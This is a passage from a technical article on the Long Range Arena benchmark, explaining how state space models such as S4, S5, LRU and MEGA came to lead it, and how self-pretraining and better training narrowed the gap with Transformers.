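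Building image structure into the Transformer made it much more accurate. When Tay and colleagues replaced its first step, which turns each pixel into a list of numbers, with a small convolution over neighbouring pixels, test accuracy rose to 75.32%. In a separate experiment, they gave the model the two-dimensional distances between pixels, and it reached 61.72%. A conventional image network scored 89.21% on the same greyscale photographs.

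Both changes made it easier for the Transformer to learn which pixels belong together, but neither gave it information from further away. Tay and colleagues left them out of the benchmark because they wanted models to learn the spatial structure from the sequence alone. That is a reasonable test, but it measures inductive bias and learning from limited data more than memory.

### Speed and memory

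The benchmark also measures cost. Tay and colleagues timed the models on Text, using 16 of Google's TPU v3 chips and the same number of examples per step. These are some of the results at 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Training steps per second | Peak memory per device (GB) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.4 | 9.48 | 54.39 |
| BigBird | 1.5 | 2.88 | 55.01 |
| Reformer | 1.1 | 2.28 | 50.67 |
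| Local Attention | 7.4 | 1.37 | 46.06 |
| Linformer | 7.7 | 0.99 | 51.36 |
| Linear Transformer | 7.8 | 1.03 | 50.55 |
| Performer | 8.0 | 1.06 | 51.41 |

Performer was 5.7 times as fast as the standard Transformer and used about a ninth of the memory, but its average accuracy was three points lower. BigBird saved memory but hardly any time. The benefits also depend on sequence length, and at 1,000 tokens Performer was only 1.2 times as fast.

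Some of these differences come from the software and hardware. Reformer relies on operations that the TPU software did not support well. Tay and colleagues did not time Sparse Transformer or Longformer because they imitated the sparse patterns of both models by masking entries in ordinary attention, which saves no computation.

### Two ways to compute the average

Later papers quote two different averages for the same Transformer scores. Tay and colleagues left out Path-X, because every model failed it and it could not affect the ranking:

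(36.37 + 64.27 + 57.46 + 42.44 + 71.40) / 5 = 54.39

Other papers include Path-X and count a failure as 50, the score for guessing:

(36.37 + 64.27 + 57.46 + 42.44 + 71.40 + 50) / 6 = 53.66

BigBird drops from 55.01 to 54.18 in the same way, while Local Attention rises from 46.06 to 46.71 because its average was below 50. The choice between the two averages matters more once some models solve Path-X. Raising that score from 50 to 95 adds 7.5 points to the six-task average and nothing to the five-task average, so comparing a five-task average with a six-task average can be seriously misleading.

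The published averages for Sinkhorn Transformer are also slightly wrong. Its five scores average 51.48, but the paper gives 51.39 and the project's online leaderboard gives 51.29. The correct figure puts the model just ahead of Performer.

### How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) examined how much a benchmark's apparent winner depends on which tasks it includes. One of their examples was the Long Range Arena, which Dehghani and Tay had also led the work on. They recalculated the ranking for different subsets of its five tasks. The next table shows what happens when one task is left out. The averages and the row for Image, which the paper did not list, are calculated from the 2020 scores.

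| Task left out | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | BigBird, 55.01 | Transformer, 54.39 | Longformer, 53.46 |
| ListOps | Sparse Transformer, 59.78 | Performer, 59.76 | BigBird, 59.75 |
| Text | BigBird, 52.76 | Transformer, 51.92 | Longformer, 51.11 |
| Retrieval | BigBird, 53.94 | Transformer, 53.62 | Longformer, 52.60 |
| Image | BigBird, 58.56 | Transformer, 57.38 | Longformer, 56.27 |
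| Pathfinder | Transformer, 50.14 | BigBird, 50.05 | Longformer, 49.40 |

The standard Transformer ranks first if Pathfinder is left out. If ListOps is left out, Sparse Transformer ranks first, though it is eighth of eleven on the full set of tasks. Seven of the eleven models rank first on at least one of the task subsets that Dehghani and colleagues list.

ListOps has so much influence on the average because its scores vary most. Their standard deviation across the models is 9.7 points, compared with 4.6 for Text, 3.7 for Pathfinder, 2.6 for Retrieval and 1.8 for Image. Tasks on which the models differ widely do more to determine their order, even though a simple average weights every task equally. Sparse Transformer scores 19 points below the standard Transformer on ListOps, which lowers its average by almost four points. Dehghani and colleagues objected more generally that averaging favours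 well-rounded models over models that excel at one task, regardless of what a user needs.

The margins behind these changes of winner are small enough to be ties in practice. Without ListOps, the top three models are within 0.03 points of one another, and without Pathfinder the top two differ by 0.09. By comparison, a score near 42% on Image has a sampling error of about half a point, because the test set has 10,000 photographs. The first results separated strong models from weak ones on particular tasks, such as ListOps, but gave little basis for naming an overall winner.

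### The rules and later use

Tay and colleagues allowed others to copy their scores into new papers only if the new model kept the original size, used no pretraining, and was tested on unchanged tasks. Researchers could not, for example, replace bytes with words or add spatial information to the images. In the project's code repository, Tay and colleagues also required a new model to keep the given number of layers and layer sizes and to have at most 10% more weights than the standard Transformer. Anyone who changed these settings could still use the tasks, but had to retrain the older models under the same conditions instead of quoting the 2020 scores.

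The official leaderboard contains the results from November 2020 and only two outside entries. IGLOO has a five-task average of 62.25, and TLB has 66.48. Neither reports success on Path-X. The owner archived the repository on 18 February 2025, which made it read-only.

Researchers still use the Long Range Arena. *LUNA* (2025), which presents a form of attention whose computation grows linearly with sequence length, reports the best average score among efficient Transformers with the same number of weights and training steps and about the same computation. Lim and Yoon (2026) used the benchmark in *Naju* to compare their state space model with others trained on a matched budget. *Preconditioned Attention* (2026) describes the benchmark as a standardised suite of five tasks, without mentioning Path-X.

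*Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (Saratchandran and Lucey, 2026) also reports results on the five tasks other than Path-X. Changing only the starting weights of Nyströmformer, another efficient Transformer, raised its average score from 58.7 to 59.6, a larger difference than the one between BigBird and the standard Transformer in 2020. Even with ordinary starting weights, Nyströmformer scored 79.8% on Retrieval, 22 points above the standard Transformer's 2020 score, although its attention only approximates the standard Transformer's.

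## How state space models came to lead the Long Range Arena

None of the Transformers in the 2020 comparison learned Path-X. Gu and colleagues introduced S4 in 2021, and it was the first model to learn the task. It also beat all earlier models on the other five tasks. S4 combines a recurrence from control theory with a special starting matrix and a fast algorithm for long convolutions. Over the next year and a half, several groups removed or replaced these parts to find out which produced the high scores.

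### From a continuous system to a recurrence

S4 treats its input as samples of a signal u(t) that changes continuously over time. A state x(t) responds to the signal, and the output y(t) depends on the state:

x'(t) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x'(t) is the rate at which the state changes. The signal is a single number at any moment and the state holds N numbers, so A is an N-by-N matrix. B is a column of N weights that feed the signal into the state, and C is a row of N weights that combine the state's numbers into the output. Training adjusts all three.

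Tokens arrive one at a time, so the model has to turn these equations into steps. It gives each token a length of time, Δ, and computes

x_k = Ā x_(k−1) + B̄ u_k

y_k = C x_k

This conversion is called discretisation. If the signal stays constant within each step, the exact result is Ā = e^(ΔA), the formula in *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024), a control theory overview. S4 uses an approximation, Ā = (I − ΔA/2)^(−1) (I + ΔA/2), where I is the identity matrix. For a one-number state with A = −1/2 and Δ = 0.1, both formulas give 0.9512. Gu, Gupta and colleagues tried both in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (2022) and found no noticeable difference in accuracy.

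### The same layer as a convolution

If the state starts at zero and the first token is u_0, the first three outputs are

y_0 = CB̄ u_0

y_1 = CĀB̄ u_0 + CB̄ u_1

y_2 = CĀ²B̄ u_0 + CĀB̄ u_1 + CB̄ u_2

The weight on a token depends only on how far back it is, so the layer is a convolution with the kernel (CB̄, CĀB̄, CĀ²B̄, ...). With a state of one number, this kernel can only shrink by the same factor at every step. Larger states allow other shapes. Suppose the state has two numbers that decay by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per step, both take in the input with weight 1, and the output is the first minus the second:

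| Tokens back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Second number | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Kernel | 0 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.604 | 0.594 |

This kernel gives no weight to the current token and the most weight to the token three places back, with weights slowly fading for earlier tokens. For the input 2, 0, 1, 0, the last output is 0.604 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.608. The recurrence ends in the state (2.358, 0.75), and the difference between those two numbers, which is its output, is also 1.608.

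During training, the whole sequence is available, so the convolution can compute all the outputs at once with fast Fourier transforms, in time roughly proportional to the sequence length. When the model generates a sequence, the recurrence produces each new token with a fixed amount of computation. The convolution works only because A, B and C are the same at every step, which is not true of Mamba.

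An S4 layer runs many of these systems side by side, one for each feature (each number in the list that represents a token), and then mixes their outputs. Nonlinear functions between the layers let the stack compute things that a single linear system can't. For Path-X, Gu and colleagues used six layers, each with 256 features and a state of 64 numbers per feature. Each layer therefore carries 16,384 numbers from one step to the next, as many as the image has pixels, so a lack of storage is unlikely to be the main difficulty. The model averages the last layer's outputs over all positions before classifying the image, so it doesn't have to carry everything to the final pixel.

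### What the HiPPO matrix stores

State space models with random starting matrices did badly in earlier work. S4 starts from a matrix that comes from HiPPO, a mathematical theory of how a state can summarise the history of a signal. With rows n and columns k numbered from zero, the matrix's entries are −√((2n+1)(2k+1)) below the diagonal, −(n+1) on the diagonal and 0 above it. For a state of three numbers, the rows are (−1, 0, 0), (−1.73, −2, 0) and (−2.24, −3.87, −3), and the matching input weights B are 1, 1.73 and 2.24.

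With these values, each number in the state has a definite meaning. The first is a running average in which an input from t units of time ago has weight e^(−t). In the second, that input has weight 1.73 (2e^(−t) − 1) e^(−t), which is positive for the last 0.69 units and negative for anything older, so the number shows whether the signal has recently been higher or lower than before. The weights for later numbers change sign more often and capture finer detail. The weights come from Legendre polynomials, a family of curves that can be added to approximate other curves, so the state holds the coefficients for an approximate reconstruction of the past signal. This reconstruction gives more weight to recent inputs and is less precise for the distant past.

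According to Gu and colleagues, replacing a random matrix with the HiPPO matrix had raised the accuracy of an earlier state space model, the LSSL, on pixel MNIST from 60% to 98%. But the LSSL was too slow and used too much memory for practical work. Computing the kernel requires many powers of Ā, which would be quick to compute if A were diagonal, meaning zero everywhere off its main diagonal. But converting the HiPPO matrix directly to diagonal form involves numbers that grow as 2^(4N/3), where N is the state size, and rounding errors ruin the result. For N = 64, these numbers reach roughly 10^25. S4 splits the matrix into a part that can be converted without this problem and a simple correction. This made it up to 30 times faster than the LSSL, with up to 400 times less memory use.

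### Why a small step size gives a long memory

In the continuous system, the state forgets at a fixed rate per unit of time. A smaller Δ fits more tokens into each unit, so the same rate of forgetting covers a longer stretch of the input. The table uses A = −1/2, for which each step multiplies the state by e^(−Δ/2):

| Δ | Steps until half is left | Left after 1,024 steps | Left after 16,384 steps |
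|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | practically nothing | practically nothing |
| 0.01 | 139 | 0.6% | practically nothing |
| 0.001 | 1,386 | 60% | 0.03% |
| 0.0001 | 13,863 | 95% | 44% |

If A is a complex number, the state also oscillates as it decays. Δ scales the speed of both, so using a small Δ to get a long memory also makes the oscillations slow. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) stresses that the behaviour of the finished recurrence depends heavily on Δ, even when the formula for A is fixed.

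Δ is trainable, and each feature has its own, so one layer can cover both short and long ranges. The example code from Gu, Gupta and colleagues draws Δ's starting values from between 0.001 and 0.1. When they kept A and B fixed during training, their simplified models' scores fell by less than one point on sequential CIFAR-10, which has 1,024 tokens, but by 11 to 14 points on speech recordings of 16,000 samples. They suspected that a poor choice of Δ explained this result.

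### The first scores and the revised ones

Gu and colleagues later updated their results. In the table, scores for single tasks are rounded to one decimal place, and the averages cover all six tasks, with the Transformer's failure on Path-X counted as 50:

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2020 | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | chance | 53.66 |
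| S4, first version | 58.4 | 76.0 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 88.1 | 80.48 |
| S4, revised | 59.6 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 86.09 |

Even the first version of S4 was almost 27 points ahead of the Transformer on average. The largest gain, 45 points, was on the Image task, where sequences are only 1,024 tokens long. S4 passed the previous best score on that task after a single pass through the training images, so longer training can't fully explain that gain.

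The revision kept the same starting matrix but added 10.8 points on Text and more than 8 on both Pathfinder and Path-X. Gu and colleagues describe the changes as minor adjustments to settings, but Gu, Gupta and colleagues list several changes to the model and its training, including a second kernel that processes the sequence backwards, a gated mixing step and a new learning-rate schedule. In *Mega*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note that the revised models were also larger and better tuned.

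The backward kernel gives every position access to later tokens as well as earlier ones. This is reasonable for classification, but it makes the score a poor measure of what a model can carry forward in its state. *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling* (2026) raises this objection to comparisons with S4 and similar models. Its recurrent network processes the sequence only from start to end and scores 84.92% on Pathfinder, close to the 86.05% of the first S4, which also ran in one direction. RWKV-v4, another one-way recurrent model, scored 58.42%.

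To see how S4 solved Path-X, Gu and colleagues rearranged its learned kernels into 128 by 128 squares, the dimensions of the image. The kernels in the first layer responded to only a few neighbouring rows. Those in the last layer covered whole columns at various spacings and spanned all 16,384 pixels. The model had therefore learned something about the two-dimensional layout from the pixel sequence alone, and it was using long kernels. The pictures don't show how much accuracy the model would lose if the distant parts of the kernels were removed.

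The HiPPO matrix made more difference to generalisation than to fitting the training data. Gu and colleagues trained models on sequential CIFAR-10 from several starting matrices, including HiPPO. Every model fitted the training images, but accuracy on held-out images varied by more than 15 points. The weaker models started from a random matrix or a random diagonal matrix. Random matrices with the same split structure as S4's also did poorly, so the structure that makes S4 fast does not explain its accuracy. With light regularisation and at most 100,000 weights, the HiPPO version reached 84.27% accuracy.

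### S4D and S5: simpler matrices and no convolution

The correction term that complicated S4's algorithm turned out to be unnecessary. Ankit Gupta had found that a model called DSS, which drops the term and keeps only the diagonal part, worked almost as well as S4. Gu, Gupta and colleagues explained this by proving that, as the state grows, the diagonal matrix with halved input weights produces the same basic kernels as the full HiPPO matrix. They also showed that this is specific to the HiPPO matrix, because removing such a term from other matrices can change the kernels completely.

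S4D needs only two lines of code to compute its kernel. Each component of the state decays and oscillates independently, and the kernel is a weighted sum of these decaying oscillations. One version, S4D-Lin, starts with the values −1/2 + iπn for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where i is the square root of −1. The real part, −1/2, sets the rate of decay, and πn sets the frequency. Another version, S4D-Inv, uses frequencies closer to those in HiPPO.

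The choice of frequencies still mattered. Multiplying all of S4D-Lin's starting frequencies by 100 or by 0.01 lowered accuracy on sequential CIFAR-10 by 7 to 8 points. Starting without oscillations, but with the same decay rates as the original HiPPO matrix, lowered it by about 5 points. On the Arena, S4D-Inv averaged 85.50, close to S4. S4D-Lin matched S4D-Inv on the five shorter tasks but did no better than chance on Path-X, which brought its average down to 78.39.

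*Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) introduced S5, which also removed the convolution. S5 replaces S4's many separate systems with one that takes all the features as input together, and it computes the recurrence directly with a parallel scan. Two successive updates, x → a₁x + b₁ and x → a₂x + b₂, combine into one update of the same form, x → a₂a₁x + a₂b₁ + b₂. The computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. S5 averaged 87.46% and scored 98.58% on Path-X.

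Smith and colleagues then tested whether S5 still needed its continuous-time form and its HiPPO start. In the "direct" versions below, training adjusts the recurrence itself instead of A and Δ:

| Form | Starting matrix | ListOps | Text | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Random | 41.50 | 81.09 | chance |
| Direct | Random antisymmetric | 49.10 | 86.42 | chance |
| Direct | Diagonal HiPPO | 58.15 | 61.93 | chance |
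| Continuous | Random | 58.50 | 69.03 | chance |
| Continuous | Random antisymmetric | 59.35 | 82.83 | chance |
| Continuous | Diagonal HiPPO | 62.15 | 89.31 | 98.58 |

Only the combination of a continuous-time parameterization and HiPPO initialization solved Path-X, and Smith and colleagues concluded that these two features probably explained the advantage over earlier linear recurrent networks. But a score at chance on Path-X doesn't prove that a design lacks the necessary memory. When they initialized S5 with the frequencies of S4D-Lin, one run reached 96.79% and the others stayed at chance, so the design could represent a good solution but training usually failed to find one.

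### The Linear Recurrent Unit: no HiPPO and no continuous time

Orvieto and colleagues solved Path-X without either feature. They started with an ordinary recurrent network inside the same kind of six-layer stack as S4 and changed one thing at a time to arrive at the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU). They used colour photographs for the Image task, so the LRU's average is not comparable with the others.

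| Version | Colour images | ListOps | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with tanh | 69.9 | 43.9 | chance | chance |
| Without tanh (linear) | 72.2 | 50.4 | chance | chance |
| Complex diagonal matrix | 86.5 | 58.8 | chance | chance |
| Separate decay and frequency | 85.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | chance |
| Decay factor always below 1 | 87.2 | 59.4 | 93.5 | chance |
| Starting decay tuned | 88.1 | 59.4 | 94.4 | chance |
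| Inputs rescaled | 89.0 | 60.2 | 95.1 | 94.2 |

Changing how the model stores its weights made the largest difference on Pathfinder. These weights are complex numbers whose size sets the decay and whose angle sets the frequency. When training adjusts their real and imaginary parts, every change affects both decay and frequency. The LRU instead trains the decay and frequency separately, and its formula keeps the size below 1 so the state can't grow without limit. The Path-X score in the last row also required the slow starting oscillations, which worked only with the rescaled inputs.

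S4's continuous-time formulas provide much the same help automatically. The exponential in e^(ΔA) separates decay from frequency. A small Δ slows the oscillations, and because B̄ is then roughly Δ times B, each token also contributes less to components with longer memory. This may explain why Smith and colleagues' direct versions failed while the LRU succeeded.

On two tasks, even the ordinary recurrent network, with tanh still in place, did about as well as the revised S4. It scored 87.2% on Text and 88.9% on Retrieval, compared with 86.82% and 90.90% for S4. The Transformer had scored 64.27% and 57.46% in 2020. Most of S4's lead over the Transformer on these tasks therefore can't come from anything specific to state space models.

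### Two sufficient conditions for a long kernel

Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Convolutional Models Great on Long Sequence Modeling?*, removed the state altogether. They argued that S4 works because its kernel has two properties, and they built a plain convolution, SGConv, to test whether these are sufficient:

- The number of parameters in the kernel grows more slowly than the sequence length.
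- The weights decay with distance, so that nearby tokens count for more than distant ones.

A kernel with a free weight at every distance breaks the first condition. For Path-X it would need 16,384 weights per feature, or about 4 million for a layer with 256 features, and a model with that many can easily overfit. SGConv builds its kernel from short pieces with d parameters each and stretches the later pieces to cover longer distances. With d = 8, twelve pieces cover 8, 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 8,192 positions, so a kernel with 96 parameters spans the whole image.

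To meet the second condition, SGConv multiplies the weights in each successive piece by a further factor, usually 1/2. The weights therefore halve each time the distance doubles, which is much slower than the exponential decay of a single state component. If the parameters are of similar size, every piece after the first has about the same total weight, because the longer pieces have proportionally smaller weights. Such a kernel favours nearby tokens but can still pick up broad patterns far away.

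SGConv averaged 87.17, about a point more than the revised S4, and scored 97.83% on Path-X. Li and colleagues also separately varied the rate of decay and the number of parameters per piece on Text. They found that decay was crucial for good accuracy, while the number of parameters mattered less within a reasonable range. The results support their claim that the two conditions are sufficient for high scores on this benchmark, but don't show that either is necessary, since they tested decay on only one task.

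### MEGA: a moving average added to attention

If a preference for nearby tokens is so useful, it might help attention too. Ma and colleagues tested this with MEGA, which smooths the input before computing attention. In its simplest form, the smoothing step is

y_t = α x_t + (1 − αδ) y_(t−1)

where x_t is the input, y_t is the average, and α and δ are trainable numbers between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, this is an ordinary exponential moving average. MEGA computes queries and keys from the averages and values from the original input, so it compares tokens partly by what surrounds them. The averaging step is itself a small state space model, but it uses only real numbers and no HiPPO matrix.

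| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D-Inv | 60.2 | 87.3 | 91.1 | 87.8 | 93.8 | 92.8 | 85.50 |
| SGConv | 61.5 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 95.5 | 97.8 | 87.17 |
| S5 | 62.2 | 89.3 | 91.4 | 88.0 | 95.3 | 98.6 | 87.46 |
| MEGA | 63.1 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 88.21 |

MEGA had the highest average score of these models, with about as many weights as the first S4. When Ma and colleagues removed its moving average, accuracy on Text and Image fell sharply. Adding back a single moving average per feature recovered much of the loss. They describe the moving average as a bias towards local dependencies that limits distant ones, yet it raised an attention model's scores on a benchmark for long-range dependencies.

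MEGA-chunk, a version that needs less compute, restricts attention to blocks of 128 tokens, or 4,096 on Path-X, and relies on the moving average to pass information between blocks. It averaged 85.66, less than half a point below the revised S4.

### The conclusion researchers drew

Many researchers took these results to mean that attention handles long dependencies poorly and state space models handle them well. The strongest argument for this starts with Path-X, which is almost the same task as Pathfinder but with a sequence 16 times as long. Transformers learn Pathfinder but not Path-X, while state space models score above 90% on both. State space models also lead on text, formulas and photographs, so their advantage doesn't depend on one kind of data. There is also a mathematical reason to expect this advantage, since the HiPPO matrix was derived to preserve a signal's history, and S4's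 learned kernels do span the whole image. On this view, a Transformer gains little from direct access to every token because it can't learn which of thousands of tokens matter.

Similar statements appear in several of the papers. Gu and colleagues attributed the earlier failures on Path-X to limits on memory or computation, or to an inability to learn such long dependencies. Li and colleagues wrote that the benchmark had shown all existing models to be poor at long-range modelling, with S4 the only exception on Path-X. Orvieto and colleagues said the benchmark was explicitly designed to require very long-range reasoning, and noted that Transformers do badly on most of it.

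MEGA keeps attention and still solves Path-X, which is hard to reconcile with the part of the argument about attention. The argument also assumes that the tasks require distant tokens and that the 2020 scores are close to the best a Transformer can achieve. Ma and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt the second assumption. When they retrained the standard Transformer, its score on Retrieval rose from 57.46% to 79.14%, while its scores on the other four tasks it could learn barely changed.

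## How much of the gap came from training and not from architecture

Two other groups also found, as Ma and colleagues did, that the Transformer's 2020 score on Retrieval was far too low. *Linear Complexity Randomized Self-attention Mechanism* (Zheng, Wang and Kong, 2022) reports 80.54% for a standard Transformer, against the 57.46% that Tay and colleagues had reported. The retrained model had two layers and 64 features per token, half as many of each as the 2020 model. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024) reports an average of 78.65% over three runs. BigBird, Performer, Linformer and Reformer also scored between 78% and 81% when Zheng and colleagues re-ran them, so the first Retrieval scores were too low for efficient Transformers as well.

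The 2020 models trained on Retrieval for only 5,000 steps, with 32 examples per step. They also classified a document from the output at one special token, whereas Zheng and colleagues averaged the outputs at all positions. Either difference could explain the jump in Retrieval scores. On the other four tasks that Transformers could learn, the new scores were within three points of the old ones. Correcting Retrieval alone raises the Transformer's six-task average from 53.7 to about 57.5, which is still almost 29 points below the revised S4's.

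Amos, Berant and Gupta argued in *Never Train from Scratch* (2023) that most of the remaining gap also came from training, and that the Arena's ban on pretraining greatly exaggerates the differences between architectures. Amos and colleagues restated the argument in a shorter version in 2025.

### Self-pretraining

Language models usually learn in two stages, first from a huge general collection of text and then from examples of a particular job. Self-pretraining keeps both stages but uses only the task's own training inputs. On the Image task it works like this:

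1. Take the training photographs and ignore their labels.
2. Hide half of the 1,024 pixels in each one at random.
3. Train the model to predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones.
4. Put a classifier in place of the layer that predicted pixels, keep the other weights, and train the model on the labels as usual.

Amos and colleagues hid 50% of the pixels on the three image tasks, 15% of the bytes on Text and Retrieval, and 10% of the tokens on ListOps. They also tried a causal version, in which the model predicts each token from the ones before it.

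The first stage adds no data, but it gives the model much more to learn from each example. The Text task has 25,000 labelled training reviews. A positive-or-negative label carries at most one bit, so all the labels come to about 3 kilobytes. A single review of 2,048 bytes, the maximum length in these experiments, gives the model about 300 bytes to predict when 15% of it is hidden.

Amos and colleagues first applied the method to Transformers with the 2020 layer sizes:

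| Training | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 2020 | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | chance | 53.66 |
| Masked self-pretraining | 59.8 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 74.2 | 88.5 | 87.7 | 81.34 |
| Causal self-pretraining | 59.2 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 81.81 |

The average rose by about 28 points, and about four of those come from the low Retrieval baseline. Amos and colleagues also changed how the model combines its outputs before classifying, but with that change and no pretraining, the model still scored at chance on Path-X. The gain on ListOps is surprising, because the digits are random and the model can rarely predict a hidden digit from its context.

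*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the masked experiment with the same code. Its scores on five tasks were within about three points of the originals. The paper left out Path-X because it would have needed roughly 16 times as much compute as Pathfinder.

### A larger Transformer with rotary position encoding

Amos and colleagues then compared S4 with a Transformer that was larger on some tasks and used rotary position encoding. The original Transformer marks a token's position by adding a list of numbers to the token's own. Rotary encoding instead changes the queries and keys. It splits each of them into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow at position i by an angle iθ. For one such pair, the contribution to the attention score between a query at position i and a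 key at position j is

|q| |k| cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows and φ is the angle between them before turning. Position affects this score only through the distance i − j. A rule such as "compare this pixel with the one 32 places back" therefore has the same form everywhere in the sequence, and the model doesn't have to learn it separately for each position.

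| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary Transformer, from scratch | 47.9 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 76.6 | 84.7 | 74.28 |
| Rotary Transformer, self-pretrained | 61.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 86.0 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 86.21 |
| S4, from scratch | 59.6 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 86.09 |
| S4, self-pretrained | 61.3 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 86.75 |

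After self-pretraining, the Transformer averages 86.21, slightly above S4 trained from scratch. The rotary Transformer had already reached 74.28 without pretraining, 20.6 points above the 2020 Transformer's average of 53.66. That improvement covers nearly two thirds of the 32.4-point gap between the 2020 Transformer and S4. The paper's headline chart compares 86.21 with 53.66, which makes pretraining look responsible for the whole rise.

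It is hard to tell how much of this came from size and how much from position encoding. On ListOps and Text, the rotary model was no larger than the 2020 model but scored 12 and 15 points higher. Size clearly helped on Image, where accuracy rose from 68.5% with 100,000 weights to 77.9% with 10 million. But when Coser and colleagues put rotary encoding into the small original model and trained it from scratch, they found almost no benefit. It scored 48.7% on Image, against 50.1% with the original encoding, and 67.9% on Pathfinder, against 67.1%. Differences in tuning probably matter too.

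The 84.7% on Path-X is the most striking of these scores, but it calls for some caution. An appendix to the same paper reports that Transformers trained from scratch on Path-X had not passed 52% training accuracy after two days on four GPUs. That result may come from the smaller model, or from a run that needed more time, since the limit for Path-X was five days. On this task, the Transformers also attended only within blocks of 4,096 pixels and their neighbouring blocks, so no single layer connected the whole image.

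Pretraining on outside text helped less than self-pretraining. Amos and colleagues took Pythia 70M, a small language model pretrained on a large text collection, and trained it on the Arena's bytes and pixels. It averaged 71.6 on the five shorter tasks, compared with 62.8 for the same architecture starting from random weights and 84.9 for the self-pretrained rotary Transformer. Pythia had to adapt to a new way of dividing the input into tokens, and most of the tasks look nothing like its original training text.

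### What pretraining did for state space models

S4 gained only 0.66 points on average from self-pretraining, and its Retrieval score fell by about two. The exception was a longer version of Path-X, with images of 256 by 256 pixels (65,536 tokens), where S4 rose from 67.8% to 87.1%. The Transformer was not tested on this version because it would have needed too much computation. Even a model designed for long sequences therefore performed well below its potential on the longest task when it was trained on labels alone.

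Amos and colleagues next asked whether S4 still needed its special design. They compared it with a diagonal linear recurrent network (DLR), which multiplies each number in its state by a complex weight and adds the input. It has none of S4's continuous-time machinery, and it lacks the input rescaling that Orvieto and colleagues had used to solve Path-X. The comparison covered ListOps, Text, Image and Path-X, which Amos and colleagues considered the hardest tasks. Each model started either from weights designed for long memory or from random ones:

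| Model and starting weights | Average, from scratch | Average, self-pretrained | Path-X, from scratch | Path-X, self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, designed | 82.9 | 84.5 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| S4, random | 74.3 | 82.8 | 73.6 | 91.1 |
| DLR, designed | 77.3 | 83.4 | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| DLR, random | 55.0 | 80.5 | chance | 94.6 |

The best and worst averages are 28 points apart when the models are trained from scratch, but only four points apart after self-pretraining. The self-pretrained DLR with designed weights also scores higher than S4 trained from scratch. The effect is clearest for the DLR with random weights, which learned nothing on Path-X from labels alone but reached 94.6% after learning to fill in missing pixels. Pretraining on the task's own data can therefore largely replace the advantage S4 gets from its formulas and starting matrix. S4 with designed weights still has the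 highest average in both columns, so these design choices are not completely redundant.

The kernels that S4 learned during pretraining also differed from those HiPPO prescribes. HiPPO fixes the rate of decay in advance, whereas the learned rates varied between tasks and layers. On Text, the learned kernels gave more weight to nearby bytes than HiPPO's did, and the model was more accurate. On Path-X, the learned kernels' peaks lined up with the 128-pixel rows.

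### Similar scores without a separate first stage

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, suspected that the Transformer simply had too little data for such a flexible model. They kept a single training stage and enriched it differently for each kind of task:

- On Image, they altered the training photographs with standard augmentation methods.
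- On ListOps, they shuffled the values inside each list, which changes the sequence but not the answer. For example, [MAX 4 6 3 ] can become [MAX 3 4 6 ].
- On Pathfinder, they added two easier sets of drawings that come with the dataset but that researchers normally leave out.
- On Text and Retrieval, they hid some bytes and trained the model to predict them at the same time as the label, adding the two errors together.

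With rotary encoding, their Transformer averaged 85.69 on the five tasks other than Path-X. On the same five tasks, the self-pretrained model of Amos and colleagues averaged 84.86 and the 2020 Transformer averaged 54.39. The same techniques raised S4's score only slightly, from 84.03 to 84.19, while S5 and MEGA scored slightly lower than in their original papers.

Miralles-González and colleagues then varied the position encoding. "Learned" encoding adds a trainable list of numbers for each position, and "sinusoidal" encoding adds fixed waves of different frequencies:

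| Position encoding | Extra techniques | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Yes | 41.3 | 64.5 | 83.3 | 67.9 | 90.5 | 69.49 |
| Sinusoidal | Yes | 47.6 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 85.5 | 92.8 | 80.28 |
| Rotary | Yes | 62.9 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 88.2 | 96.3 | 85.69 |
| Rotary | No | 43.9 | 69.7 | 85.3 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 64.98 |

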